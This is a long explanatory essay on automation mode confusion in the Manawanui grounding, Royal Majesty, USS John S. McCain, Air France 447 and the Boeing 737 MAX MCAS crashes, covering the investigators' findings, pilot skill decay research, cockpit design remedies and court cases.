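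Everyone who arrived then adopted the mistaken diagnosis. The officer of the watch told the captain that he had full power astern and the ship was not stopping. She had the crew announce a machinery breakdown. People tried the backup controls, which did nothing, and inspected the thruster room, where they found no damage. That report reached the bridge at 18:22:39, but five more minutes passed before somebody asked about taking the ship out of auto. Each check that found nothing wrong with the machinery made a failure less likely, but the crew had started by assuming that something was broken, and their search did not include checking the mode.

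### Twelve contributing factors

The Court separated the direct causes, without which the accident would not have happened, from twelve contributing factors, which made it more likely. The direct causes were that the ship was heading towards land, that the crew were no longer aware the autopilot was on, and that they mistakenly believed the thrusters had failed and did not follow the emergency card.

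| Factor | What the Court found |
|---|---|
| Training and experience | Key officers lacked training specific to the ship, and the lead surveyor was not qualified for the role |
| Survey planning | The survey team had weeks of notice but produced no written plan |
| Orders, instructions and procedures | Some did not exist, some contradicted others, and the chapter on military survey procedures was empty |
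| Operational risk management | The ship did not sufficiently identify, discuss or reduce the risks of the survey |
| Force generation, meaning the preparation of a ship for operations | The ship had not completed a work-up, its main period of training and assessment, since entering service |
| Operational release | There was no evidence that the navy had approved the ship for surveying |
| Supervision | The supervisor's role lacked a clear definition, and the supervisor did not understand the ship well enough |
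| Violations | Personnel departed from existing orders, including those on navigation and certification |
| Haste | Time pressure influenced the survey, though proper planning could have avoided it |
| Leadership | Those responsible for readiness, planning and risk assessment did this work inadequately |
| Distraction | The supervisor could have chosen a better moment for a discussion |
| Hollowness, meaning gaps in staffing | The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45 |

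Training and supervision bear most directly on the autopilot. None of the three people responsible for the ship's movements in the last minute had properly met the navy's requirement for a "platform endorsement", a certificate that an officer understands a particular ship's systems, procedures and handling. The captain had commanded Manawanui since December 2022 without one. The supervisor, aboard since June 2023, also lacked one and had not finished the courses on azimuth thrusters. The officer of the watch had one, but the Court decided that he had not been eligible for it because he too had missed required training.

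The supervisor was there as a safeguard for the survey, but he had the same gaps in training as the officer. To catch a mode error, he needed to know what the ship would look like with the autopilot on. As the turn failed, his advice was about which way to turn and whether to use the bow thruster.

Missing certificates do not explain everything. An officer with both the endorsement and the thruster training came to the bridge with the captain, and another endorsed officer took over the thruster controls after the grounding. The autopilot still stayed on for nearly ten minutes. Better-trained people can also accept a wrong diagnosis, and these officers had arrived while colleagues were describing the emergency as a loss of propulsion.

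### Is "human error" enough?

The navy's chief, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, attributed the grounding to "a series of human errors" when the navy published the interim findings in November 2024, gCaptain reported. That explanation is accurate but incomplete. The final report found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure. A working procedure existed, and its first step was simple.

But the phrase does not explain why a small slip led to the loss of a ship. In open water, the same mistake would have caused a few minutes of confusion. Here it happened half a nautical mile from a reef, in uncharted water, on a survey for which nobody had loaded a navigation plan into the ship's electronic chart. The factors involving planning, risk and haste left the ship little room for a mistake, and those involving training, supervision and distraction let the mistake continue. An inquiry that looked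 only at the officer of the watch would have missed most of these factors.

The Court decided against looking for a single root cause because doing so would draw attention away from how the factors interacted. Nor did it treat every gap as decisive. It thought complete survey procedures might not have changed the outcome, because the lead surveyor lacked the qualifications and experience for the job anyway. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), Golding described a gap between "work as imagined and work as done". The navy had assumed that officers were certified, the task was approved and the record of hazards was current. But a review had required the ship's risk register to be updated by June 2023, and the update was still outstanding when the ship grounded.

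None of the twelve factors is the design of the ship's controls, in contrast to the NTSB's findings on Asiana 214. A captioned photograph in gCaptain shows the autopilot button and the thruster controls as separate items on the bridge. If the thruster controls themselves did not show that the autopilot was on, an officer could move them and see no effect on steering without looking at the one indication that explained why.

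A brighter lamp on the button would probably have helped only a little. When Mumaw's team tracked airline pilots' eyes, the pilots often failed to take in a mode display directly in front of them. Another general alarm might not have helped much either, since an alarm on Manawanui's electronic chart began sounding at 18:15:20 and nobody on the recording commented on it.

An alert triggered by the failed order looks more promising. When an officer tries to turn the ship by hand while the autopilot is on, the controls could vibrate, or a voice could announce that the autopilot is steering. On Manawanui, this would have happened at 18:14:47, more than three minutes before impact, when the officer was attending to those controls and wondering what they were doing. It would also have given the crew reason to doubt a thruster failure before anyone suggested one.

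A designer could go further and let any large movement of the thruster controls switch off the autopilot. That would have turned the ship at the first attempt. But someone who knocked a control in passing could then disconnect the autopilot while everyone still believed it was steering. A good design would need a threshold that an accidental knock rarely reaches and a clear announcement whenever the autopilot disconnects.

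### The courts martial

The inquiry recommended that the navy consider further investigation of possible offences, and three officers now face charges. The New Zealand Defence Force (2026) announced on 2 March 2026 that one officer is charged with negligently causing a ship to be lost and two with negligently permitting it. One of those two is also charged with negligently failing to perform a duty. The main offence carries up to two years in prison. A retired law professor told Samoa News, in *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking*, that he believed such charges had never been laid in New Zealand before.

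PINA's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged* (2026) reports that the captain, Commander Gray, will defend the charges. Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial* reports that she is also accused of failing to assess the risks of the survey properly, and that her barrister said she denied the charges. In March 2026 the trial had no date or location. A court martial has to decide whether individuals were negligent, which the inquiry did not do, so an acquittal would not refute the inquiry's account of how the ship was lost.

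### Royal Majesty: a mode the machine changed

Somebody on Manawanui had switched the autopilot on and could, in principle, have remembered doing so, whereas the equipment on the cruise ship Royal Majesty changed mode by itself. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose within an hour. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current.

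The receiver sounded a brief alarm and showed "DR" in small characters on its display. Nobody on watch understood what had happened. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, which was not programmed to detect that they were now estimates.

This made the error very hard to see from the bridge. The autopilot kept the reported position on the planned track, so it looked correct when the officers plotted it on the chart. Meanwhile, wind and current were pushing the ship sideways. It ran aground near Nantucket about 34 hours after leaving port, some 17 nautical miles off course, an average drift of only half a knot. Nobody was hurt.

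The officers had other evidence. A separate radio-navigation system, Loran-C, was working, but they did not properly check the satellite position against it. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected a different one, and mistook it for that one. The next officer on watch never saw the following buoy but told the captain that he had. When lookouts later reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows, this officer did not change course.

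After a day and a half of positions that seemed perfect, the crew had learned to interpret what they saw outside to match the display. The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, inadequate training by the cruise line and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system. The design fault seems to me relevant here in a way it is not on Manawanui, because no officer had chosen dead reckoning and so none could have remembered doing so.

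### USS John S. McCain: control in the wrong hands

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) traces the collision to a handover between two sailors sitting side by side.

The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from a touch screen and struggling to keep up. The captain ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the speed from the next station. The crew unintentionally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder to stay on course. When the steering moved to the other station, the rudder returned to the centre, the ship began to swing left, and the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

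As on Manawanui, the crew mistakenly believed they had a mechanical failure. The steering worked, but it was controlled from a station whose operator did not know he had control. When the crew then tried to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller shaft because the controls for the two shafts were not linked. The faster right shaft pushed the ship further left, into the tanker's path. The crew regained control of the steering about three minutes after losing it, too late to avoid the collision.

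The ship was in a backup steering mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. The NTSB mainly blamed the US Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of the backup mode and the crew's failure to follow the procedure for a loss of steering as contributing factors. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from another ship with a different steering system. Golding described a similar problem in New Zealand, where sailors must adapt to new procedures each time they change ships.

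### Three faults that need different repairs

All three crews were wrong about what was controlling their ship, but a repair for one of these faults may do nothing for another.

When an operator forgets which mode a system is in, as on Manawanui, the system should remind them when they act on the mistaken belief. The thruster controls were a good place for a reminder because the officer was using them. The same reminder would have been useless on Royal Majesty, whose officers gave no order that the system failed to carry out. A machine that changes its own mode has to keep showing the crew the change until somebody acknowledges it, and pass the warning to any other equipment that relies on its data. Checking against another source also helps, but only if that source is independent. On Royal Majesty, comparing the autopilot's position with the receiver's would have found nothing, because the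 autopilot got its position from the receiver, but comparing either with Loran-C would have exposed the error.

When control is transferred between two people, each needs to know which controls the other has. The usual remedy is a handshake, in which the operator at one station offers control, the operator at the other accepts it, and both say aloud what has moved. On John S. McCain, this would have needed to cover steering and speed separately. A handshake takes a few seconds, and designers cannot require one in every case because an emergency station must be able to take control from a station that has failed. The same problem arises with crewless ships, when control passes between the vessel and a person ashore.

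The distinction is not always clear. Asiana's autothrottle changed its own mode, but only because of what the pilot had done to the levers. Even so, the distinction helps investigators ask whether the operator ever had the missing information. The officer on Manawanui probably once had it, so the distraction and the repeated switching matter. The officers on Royal Majesty had only a short alarm and two small letters to alert them, and better memory would not have helped.

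## Air France 447 (2009): manual flying after the autopilot disconnected

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked its speed probes, and the autopilot had disconnected. The engines and flight controls worked throughout, and the speed displays were correct again after about a minute. By then, the pilot flying had pulled the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft stayed stalled until it hit the water. Unlike the Asiana crew, who did not know that their automation had stopped controlling the speed, this crew knew at once that they had to fly by hand.

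The fullest account is the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. It draws on both flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

### From disconnection to impact

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, in an area of storms, when the captain went to rest at about 02:00 and left two co-pilots at the controls. The co-pilot flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them on that aircraft type. The co-pilot monitoring, in the left seat, had more than twice as many hours, but the captain had implicitly chosen the less experienced man as his stand-in.

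An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, all electrically heated. Ice crystals probably built up inside the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. The pressure in the tubes dropped, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. With three probes, the computers can reject one reading that disagrees with the other two, but this protects much less well against ice, which can block several probes at once. When the computers could no longer find speeds that agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected.

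The flight controls changed as well. A330 pilots fly with a sidestick, and computers use its position to move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called the control law. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Flight 447 switched to a form of alternate law that has no such limit, which left the crew with only a warning to protect them from a stall. A control law is in effect a mode, and it changed without any action by the pilots.

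| Time | What the pilots did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up | Rolled right, began to climb and briefly sounded its stall warning |
| 02:10:16 | The monitoring pilot announced the loss of the speeds, and the pilot flying moved the stick almost from stop to stop in roll | Raised its nose to 11° and climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute |
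| By 02:10:36 | The monitoring pilot asked several times for a descent, and the pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat | Kept climbing, at about 37,000 feet |
| 02:10:51 | The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again | Sounded the stall warning continuously, peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returned | Fell at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stopped |
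| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying pushed the nose down | Sounded the stall warning again |
| 02:14:28 | | Still falling at 10,912 feet per minute, nose 16° up, when the recordings ended |

The climb caused the stall because the aircraft gained height by losing speed. It was moving through the thin air at roughly 460 knots, although the display, which depends on air pressure, had shown about 275. At that speed, a climb of 3,000 feet uses up about a third of an aircraft's kinetic energy unless the engines supply extra thrust, and they were already producing less than level flight required. The aircraft also had little speed to lose, since in cruise the stall warning triggers only about 40 knots below normal speed.

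The pilot flying needed to make very little pitch input. Even in alternate law, an A330 roughly holds its flight path when nobody touches the stick, so he needed only moderate roll corrections to keep the wings level until the probes cleared.

### A warning that returned when the nose came down

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, and these need a strong enough airflow to give a valid reading. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the A330's computers therefore discard the angle, mainly to prevent false warnings, and the stall warning does not sound.

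Flight 447 was moving much faster than 60 knots, but the air was striking it from so far below the nose that the probes registered very little speed. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which is the correct response to a stall, the measured speed rose past 60 knots and the stall warning came back. When he pulled up, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped. Pilots usually take an alarm that follows an action as a sign that the action was wrong, but this one followed the correct action. The BEA found that the pilot flying reacted to the returning warning at least twice by pulling the nose up.

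This reversal can help explain why the crew did not recover, but not why the aircraft stalled. The stall warning worked properly for its first 54 seconds, and nobody lowered the nose enough in response. By the time it stopped, the angle of attack was above 40°, and the BEA thought that only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered. The reversal may have misled the captain most. He had seen none of the events that led to the descent. He entered the cockpit at about the moment the warning stopped, then heard it start and stop repeatedly among other alarms.

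On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who tries to hold altitude while losing speed has to pull increasingly hard, and can feel the loss of speed through the stick. An A330 in alternate law can slow into a stall without any movement of the stick. The Asiana trainee had lost a similar cue because he had not trimmed his aircraft.

The second cue came from the flight director. Its crossbars disappeared when the speeds became invalid and reappeared automatically when enough data returned, but in a different mode, which called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Following them would have kept the nose too high, and neither pilot mentioned the mode change. The BEA considered it likely that the crossbars influenced the pilot flying, but this is an inference because the recorders did not store the crossbars' positions and investigators had to reconstruct them.

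### Which explanations the record supports

Surprise explains the first few seconds well. The autopilot disconnected for no obvious reason, at night, just after the crew had been steering around bad weather, and the BEA thought any crew would have been startled. It attributed the violence of the pilot flying's first nose-up input to that shock, a lack of practice at high altitude and an unfamiliar control law. It found his continued pulling harder to explain by surprise. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or following the flight director crossbars. He never told his colleague what he was trying to do, so the recordings don't show why he kept pulling.

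There is strong evidence of weak manual handling at high altitude. The pilot flying made control inputs that were much too large, and neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at cruising altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning. In cruise, the wing's angle of attack is normally only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the stall warning, and pilots do not learn how small that margin is from low-altitude exercises.

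The pilots' problem was mostly that they had never learned the manual flying this situation required, so Flight 447 is weaker evidence of skill decay than people often assume. Decay may have made matters worse. The monitoring pilot had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but made only nine landings, and an internal Air France review had found that long-haul pilots sometimes handled aircraft poorly. However, we can't determine from either fact how well these two pilots had once flown.

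The pilots' coordination broke down early. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked for a descent, but he did not give a target altitude or nose angle. The pilot flying agreed, lowered the nose a little and went on climbing. One A330 pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his sidestick, especially at night. Later, the monitoring pilot took control with a brief call, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying anything. The BEA judged that even the vague request to descend would have been enough for the moment if the pilot flying had acted on it fully. Better coordination could therefore still have prevented the stall.

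"Loss of situation awareness" accurately describes what happened to the pilots but does not explain what caused it. Neither pilot ever mentioned the stall warning or the buffet, the heavy shaking that comes with a stall. The pilot flying said he had the impression that they were going fast, cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The cues and the pilots' training help explain this misunderstanding. The cockpit's message screen showed a maximum speed and no minimum. Pilots' courses associated buffet with flying too fast as well as too slowly, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. He may also have believed, as many pilots did, that an Airbus could not stall, which is true only in normal law.

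The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that almost every crew who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. None had applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, yet those flights stayed close to their original path and came to no harm. Ignoring the first warnings and missing the procedure were therefore ordinary behaviour, which suggests problems with the training and the cockpit design. Flight 447 differed in its sustained climb, where its crew's handling and coordination mattered more.

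### Which flying skills fade

Flying by hand takes at least two kinds of skill. One is hand–eye control, which means scanning the instruments and moving the controls. The other is reasoning, which means knowing where the aircraft is, working out what comes next and recognising when an instrument is wrong. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand–eye skills held up well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their reasoning skills deteriorated significantly.

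Airline pilots keep working in the cockpit rather than stopping for four months. They are supposed to check the automation's work while it flies, which might maintain their skills. To test this, Casner's team put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of 17,844 flight hours, in a simulator at NASA. A second pilot did the tasks they delegated but gave no advice. Each pilot flew an arrival on autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's guidance, and then by hand without it. Each pilot had three assignments each for course, speed and altitude, so each entry below is out of 48.

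| Error during the arrival | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 10 knots off speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| More than 300 feet off altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Errors were more common in manual flight, but the differences were not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of recent practice. Performance was worse in the missed approach, or go-around. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 assignments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but the group flew reasonably well overall.

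The team then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained with beacons, but none still practised with them. Fifteen reached the beacon, but the pilots missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by an average of 4,686 feet. In the hand-flown arrivals, the average altitude error was less than 1,000 feet. An error of several thousand feet suggests that a pilot forgot or misunderstood a step, since poor control alone would rarely take an aircraft so far from its assigned altitude.

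Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that announces instrument failures and staged three failures. In the last, they blocked the air-pressure sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, which is close to what happened on Flight 447. Overall, the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with recognising failures and navigating than with controlling the aircraft. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work" and that the worrying problems appeared there.

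About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more while they used the automation did worse on the reasoning tasks. That fits the idea that people keep their reasoning skills by mentally following what the automation is doing, though pilots who find the reasoning difficult may simply let their minds wander more.

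The experiment had only sixteen volunteers, and nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. It shows which skills were weak, but we have to infer that those skills had faded. These pilots had also become strong in basic instrument flying before they relied on automation. Younger pilots may have less skill to lose, a concern Bainbridge raised about later generations of plant operators.

Other research is less reassuring about hand–eye control. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that long-haul airline pilots followed the radio beams of an instrument landing system significantly less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson et al. (2010) also compared airline pilots' handling with their recent flying, and Casner's team cited the study as showing some atrophy.

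These results can be reconciled because the studies measured performance differently. *Flying the Needles* used average deviation from the beam, which can detect a small loss of precision. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and a sample of 16 would reveal only a large effect of practice. Pilots can become measurably less smooth while staying within 10 knots and 300 feet. Reasoning skills seem to fade more than hand–eye skills, or at least with worse consequences, but the evidence does not show that hand–eye skills last indefinitely.

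None of these experiments tested car drivers or ships' officers. A driver who uses partial automation on the motorway may still steer by hand in town every day, and so get far more practice than a long-haul pilot. But little of that practice is at motorway speed, so it may not help much if the system fails there.

### Hand-flying, stall practice and training for surprise

The simplest remedy is to let pilots fly by hand more often, as the NTSB asked Asiana to do, but this gives long-haul pilots little practice. In the six months before the crash, Flight 447's monitoring pilot made 11 take-offs and 9 landings. If he had flown by hand for five minutes at each, he would have gained less than two hours of practice. *Flying the Needles* proposes more targeted training or letting long-haul pilots also fly short-haul routes, where they would land more often each day.

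Flying without the autopilot but with the flight director on does little to maintain the skills that fade most. The pilot practises controlling the aircraft by following the flight director's crossbars, but the computer still works out where the aircraft should go. In Casner's survey, 11 of the 16 pilots sometimes flew this way to keep their skills sharp.

Opponents of more hand-flying can point to the same experiment. On the arrival, pilots made speed errors on 8% of assignments with the autopilot, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15% by hand without it. The increase was not statistically significant, but if it is real, practice adds some risk to ordinary flights to prepare pilots for a rare emergency. Hand-flying also takes up attention that both pilots need in busy airspace. The risk of practising at cruising altitude with passengers aboard would outweigh the benefit,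 because an airliner flies close to its stall warning there. Pilots can reasonably practise hand-flying on quiet approaches in good weather and high-altitude handling in the simulator.

An easier option is for pilots to work through the computer's decisions themselves. Airlines already expect this to some extent. When the computer works out a new point at which to begin the descent, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own. This exercises the reasoning that faded most in Casner's experiment, and the autopilot can stay on. However, pilots may not keep this up for years, because the computer is almost never wrong.

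The BEA asked European regulators to require regular training in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. Flight 447 gives some reason to doubt how well such training transfers. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, the pilot flying less than four months before. They did not connect that exercise with what they saw over the Atlantic. In the simulator, they knew the scenario, and the speeds disagreed without a stream of error messages. On Flight 447, the messages came so quickly that there seemed to be several separate failures.

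The pilot flying may have applied a procedure meant for a different situation. The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off called for full thrust and a nose-up angle of 12.5°. He selected full thrust and held the nose at roughly that angle, and the BEA thought he might have been recalling that procedure. Near the ground, the engines have thrust in reserve and the crew must avoid losing height. At 38,000 feet, the engines had little extra thrust, and the aircraft had to descend to recover. Training pilots in a response without explaining the reason for it can therefore do harm.

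The BEA also wanted instructors to build surprise into simulator sessions, because pilots who expect a failure do not learn how they react to an unexpected one. It based this argument on what went wrong on Flight 447, which is a reason to try surprise training but does not prove that it works. A good test would train one group with varied, unannounced failures and another with the usual ones, then give both an unfamiliar failure months later. Even that test would take place in a simulator, where pilots half expect trouble. Evidence from real emergencies is hard to get because they are rare and crews who recover often report them too vaguely to be of much use.

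A startled crew may never use its training well, so changes to the cockpit deserve at least as much attention as training. The BEA suggested that the flight director should stay off until a pilot turns it back on, and that it might help to keep the stall warning active even when the measured speed is very low. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack. A plain message that the speeds disagreed would have helped too, because the computers had detected the disagreement but the screen listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The BEA found that designers had counted on crews to stabilise the aircraft and then find the right procedure. Designers made a similar assumption about pilots with the Boeing 737 MAX. On Flight 447, the crew's failure to stabilise the aircraft made it almost inevitable that they would not find the procedure,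 because they could hardly diagnose the problem while they were losing control.

### Acquittal, conviction and a further appeal

In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter but held them liable under civil law. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal and fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

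Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that the appeal judges criticized the first court for ignoring the causal chain in which the pilots' actions took place. They faulted Airbus for underestimating the seriousness of the probe failures and not informing the airlines whose aircraft had those probes. The case against Air France concerned inadequate training for probe icing and poor information about the procedure, according to Zougmore (2026) in *Crash du Rio-Paris*.

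On this reasoning, a pilot's mistake does not relieve a company of responsibility if the company's own failures helped cause it. The BEA's evidence about other crews supports this view, because if trained pilots regularly dismiss a stall warning, their employer and the manufacturer cannot easily claim that they could not have foreseen another crew doing the same. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* describes the BEA report as focused mainly on the pilots and contrasts it with the court's wider account. This exaggerates a real difference, because the BEA also blamed the training, the design of the warning and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

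AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", a stronger conclusion than the BEA's. The European regulator had also studied the icing incidents, confirmed that the failure was serious and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Regulators had not required the high-altitude stall training that the pilots lacked. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the probes, and Air France had modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. A criminal court judges only the parties before it, and neither the regulators nor the dead pilots were on trial. The verdict is therefore best understood as a finding about the companies' guilt, and it does not rule out that others contributed to the accident.

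Both companies said they would appeal the conviction to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a complete retrial could follow if the court finds fault with the ruling.

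## Boeing 737 MAX (2018–2019): a design that counted on fast pilot reactions

Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Whereas the designers of Air France 447's aircraft had relied on the crew to stabilise it after the automation disconnected, Boeing relied on crews to notice that the automation was acting wrongly and stop it at once. That assumption allowed MCAS to meet a lower standard of reliability.

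### How MCAS worked

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during design that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The company made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

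MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilot's control column moves only the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. When the stabiliser is badly set, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing the column to hold the nose in place. On the 737, pilots remove this force by moving the stabiliser with trim switches on the control wheel.

In the original design, MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps up.

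1. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors, without comparing it with the other.
2. If the angle was above a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. If a pilot used the trim switches, it stopped.
4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot finished trimming, it moved the stabiliser again.

When the sensor reads correctly, lowering the nose reduces the angle and the process ends. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the process could repeat indefinitely, and a pilot who undid only part of each movement would be further out of trim each time.

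Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6° of stabiliser movement. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the first crash, explains that in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to improve handling at low speeds and raised the limit at these speeds to 2.5°. Aircraft fly at these speeds just after take-off, so MCAS could move the stabiliser furthest when the crew had little height to recover.

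### Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement left sensor that read about 20° too high. The false reading also affected the stall warning and the captain's speed and altitude displays, so one fault set off many alerts. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, as the nose wheel left the runway. Messages appeared because the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Later, an automated voice warned of low airspeed, while the low-speed and high-speed limits on the captain's display merged, leaving no safe speed between them.

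The crew retracted the flaps two minutes after take-off, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and began trimming the nose up about 11 seconds after the movement started. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, so extending them stopped it, although the crew did not know the system existed. Two minutes later the flaps came up again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of this.

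MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain trimmed against each activation and mostly kept control of the altitude. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. He began reading it 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked for its memorised steps, and repeatedly broke off to answer air traffic control.

The checklist was unlikely to help. It required pilots to compare their airspeed displays once the aircraft was stable and in trim, but MCAS kept the aircraft from reaching that state. A speed also counted as unreliable only if it was off by more than 20 knots, and the two displays differed by about 15.

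At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. The stabiliser was then at 5.4 units on the trim scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down.

| MCAS activation began | Duration | Trim after it | First officer's nose-up trimming | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds in all | 65 pounds |
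| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

The first officer pulled harder and harder, reaching a peak of 103 pounds (47 kg), but trimmed too little. When a manufacturer demonstrates that an aircraft is controllable, the certification rules allow a pull of at most 75 pounds, with two hands and for a short time. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller, answered "it's ok". The recording ended at 06:31:54, one minute after the first officer took control.

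### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, 59° higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook, a general caution alert came on, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed.

After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. Three seconds after it stopped, the captain began trimming but reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS acted again. He undid all of this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim because of the first.

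The crew then discussed the two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the trim switches on the control wheels, the quickest way to reverse its effect. The pilots had to keep pulling back on the control columns. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the crew had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and the nose dropped.

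The safest order was therefore to trim the aircraft fully with the electric switches, then cut off the motor and finish by hand. This crew chose the right switches to cut off the motor but used them before the aircraft was back in trim.

### What the pilots knew

Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual that the Lion Air pilots used, whereas the autothrottle mode that the Asiana pilots misunderstood was in their manuals, though poorly described.

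The Lion Air pilots also had no alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The MAX's certified design included one, but because of a software error it appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing found the error after the MAX entered service, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for the next software update.

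A third piece of information was missing because the previous crew had not fully reported what happened on their flight. The aircraft had behaved the same way the previous evening, flying from Denpasar to Jakarta, and the captain eventually stopped the movement with the cutout switches. He reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light to the engineers, but did not mention the shaking column or the switches. He also did not know that MCAS was responsible. In a separate report to the airline, he wrote that the speed trim system, an older function that MCAS extended, had run "to the wrong direction".

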